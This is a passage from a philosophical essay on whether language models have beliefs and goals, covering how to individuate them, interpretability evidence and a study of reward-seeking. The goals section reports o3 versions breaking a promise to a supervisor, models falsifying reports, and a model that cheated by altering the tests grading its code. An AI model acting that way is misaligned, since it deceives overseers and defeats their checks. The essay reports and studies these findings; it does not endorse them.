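- **The model**, defined by its design and its weights.
- **A physical instance**, which is a particular piece of hardware running the model.
- **A virtual instance**, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- **A thread**, which is a whole conversation, even if the company switches to a different model partway through.
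- **A persona**, which is a stable character that the model adopts, such as the helpful assistant.

A language model's beliefs and goals are unlikely to belong to the hardware, because different data centres may process successive replies in one conversation, and a single chip may process many conversations at once. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers instead chooses the thread and says it has "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs.

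Interpretivists will choose whichever candidate lets them predict behaviour best. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman took this approach in 2025. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman ascribed to each instance the desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, along with any goals in its instructions. Beckmann and Butlin object that this misses cases where a conversation gradually leads a model to adopt a different character with different values. An interpretivist could predict behaviour in those cases better by ascribing the beliefs to the character.

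The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting character is an illusion. He imagines a clinic where patients see a different doctor each time, and one doctor argues that this makes no difference because the next one will get a full transcript. The next doctor is still somebody else, and Birch thinks the same is true when different machines produce successive replies from a transcript.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, answer that two running copies of one model work in exactly the same way. They say the proper comparison is therefore with a second doctor who has all the first one's memories and habits, and in that case it is much less clear that nothing has continued. They also think that the user and the model create the character together, as players create characters in Dungeons & Dragons, and that Birch is wrong to look for it inside the model. In their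 view, the character exists as one of Dennett's real patterns because we can't predict the conversation efficiently without it.

If Keeling and Street are right, no state of the model alone is the character's belief, because the character's mind is partly in the user's brain. That seems plausible for a long, playful conversation, but less so for a model that works unattended on a program for an hour. Ascribing beliefs to the model may help us predict what it will do just as well as in the conversation, even though no user is helping to create the character.

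Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch by looking at what the model stores. Whenever a model processes a token, it saves some of the numbers it computes, and attention uses them later. These saved numbers can include something like an intention. When the model Claude was asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", an internal feature for "rabbit" was active before it began the new line, and it ended that line with "rabbit".

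They also tried changing the stored numbers. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation that had drawn it into playing a mysterious conscious being. Then, without changing the text, they shifted the numbers stored for the model's own earlier words by about 15% towards the pattern for the ordinary assistant. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model described itself as a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one as a "language model" every time. On 12 further questions, the average score fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (entirely the assistant) to 9 (entirely the mysterious being).

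This is a small experiment on one model, but it shows that the transcript alone didn't determine the answers. The edit changed a whole character at once, so the result is not evidence that each belief has its own internal state.

The stored numbers also raise the problem of counting beliefs again. When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually recalculates the numbers from the transcript, and they come out almost exactly the same. On the virtual instance view, we could say that one intention to write "rabbit" has continued throughout, even though the first server's physical state may be gone and a second one has taken its place. Likewise, the woman kept believing that the shop was shut while her brain moved the memory to different cells.

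If the company switches to a different model instead, the new model calculates quite different numbers and may settle on a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a new mind has taken over. An identity theorist might prefer their view to Chalmers's thread view, because a belief that lasted through the switch could not be identical to a single kind of internal state.

Researchers may also need to know which persona a model is playing before they can say whose belief or preference they have found. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Gilg and colleagues of an internal pattern that is strong when a model likes a task. When the model played the ordinary assistant, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but it became strong for phishing when the model played an "evil" persona. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar effect for truth.

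### Goals and graders

Goals are harder to probe for than beliefs. Researchers can train a truth probe on statements they know to be true, but nobody has a list of a model's real goals to train on. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used a behavioural test instead.

The researchers studied models trained with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. The two are indistinguishable as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

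To separate them, the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the leaders of OpenAI wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI system behaves, so the models had no examples of such behavior to imitate.

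The researchers didn't just state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might treat that as a test. They also had to give the grader and the developers opposite preferences, because when an earlier version mentioned only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing.

In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The researchers ran the test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training:

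| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the main effect was that it became honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result. Across 14 coding tests, models also increasingly sided with the grader on matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, as training went on. Their choices changed much less in conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers.

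The team also tested a model that had learned to cheat by altering the tests that graded its code. On one coding choice, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model with the same kind of training, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

We might naturally describe the late version of o3 as wanting to please its grader. Højmark and colleagues define a reward-seeking model as one that represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. Representing the grader is an internal state, but the test measures only whether the beliefs guide the model's actions, by comparing how it acts when its beliefs differ. The test therefore identifies a pattern in the model's behavior, though a deeper one than we could find by watching the model in ordinary conditions.

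The test also can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour. A model might care about the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval only to avoid being modified. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. They also allow that a model may seek reward in some kinds of task and not in others. Both choices make sense if "it wants to please its grader" describes a pattern of behaviour. Someone who thinks the phrase names a particular internal state will want to know which goal the model had.

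There is also some evidence from inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on its model Claude Fable 5, which had an internal representation connected with graders. When Anthropic's researchers altered the activations to counteract this representation, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

This shows that a representation of the grader affected what the model did, but that representation isn't the same thing as a desire to please the grader. If we made a woman forget where she buys milk, she would stop going there, but we wouldn't have found her desire for milk. The desire to please the grader might be a separate state that uses the representation, or it might just be how the whole network responds to the representation.

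### Finding a state for each belief

Researchers can inspect these networks completely, so a defender of token identity should be able to say which physical state a given belief is, and not only that it must be one. The best evidence would be an internal state that researchers could recognise each time it occurred without first working out what the model believed. Changing that state would change everything that depends on the belief, however researchers worded the question, and would leave unrelated beliefs alone. The state would also have to begin and end when the belief did.

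The Othello network comes closest to a case where a belief names a particular internal state. Researchers needed to know the positions of the tiles to train their probes, but after that they could read the board from the activations alone, and changing one tile in the activations changed the network's moves to fit the new board. But a tile on a square is an unusually simple thing to have a belief about. The edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome in a language model failed on prompts that approached the same fact from the other direction.

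Smolin and Wilder suggest that behavioural studies can tell researchers what to look for inside a model. Suppose researchers estimate a model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease, then search for an internal state that rises and falls with it across all 16 prompts. If they find one, and changing it shifts all 16 answers as the formula predicts, the belief is like one of the electrician's lamps. But they might find that each prompt depends on a different internal state, with nothing in common except that the answers fit together. That would be evidence against token identity, because a single degree of belief would describe the model's behaviour very well without corresponding to any single internal state.

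An identity theorist could still say that the belief is all those conditions taken together. But we could pick out those conditions only by knowing the belief first, as with *a* + 2*b* = 3 in the two-connection network.

A failed search would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because the state might have a form that nobody looked for. Marks and Tegmark found that as sentences used more words like "and" and "or" to join their parts, probes worked better at later layers. Someone who searched only an earlier layer might have concluded that the model had no settled view about those sentences.
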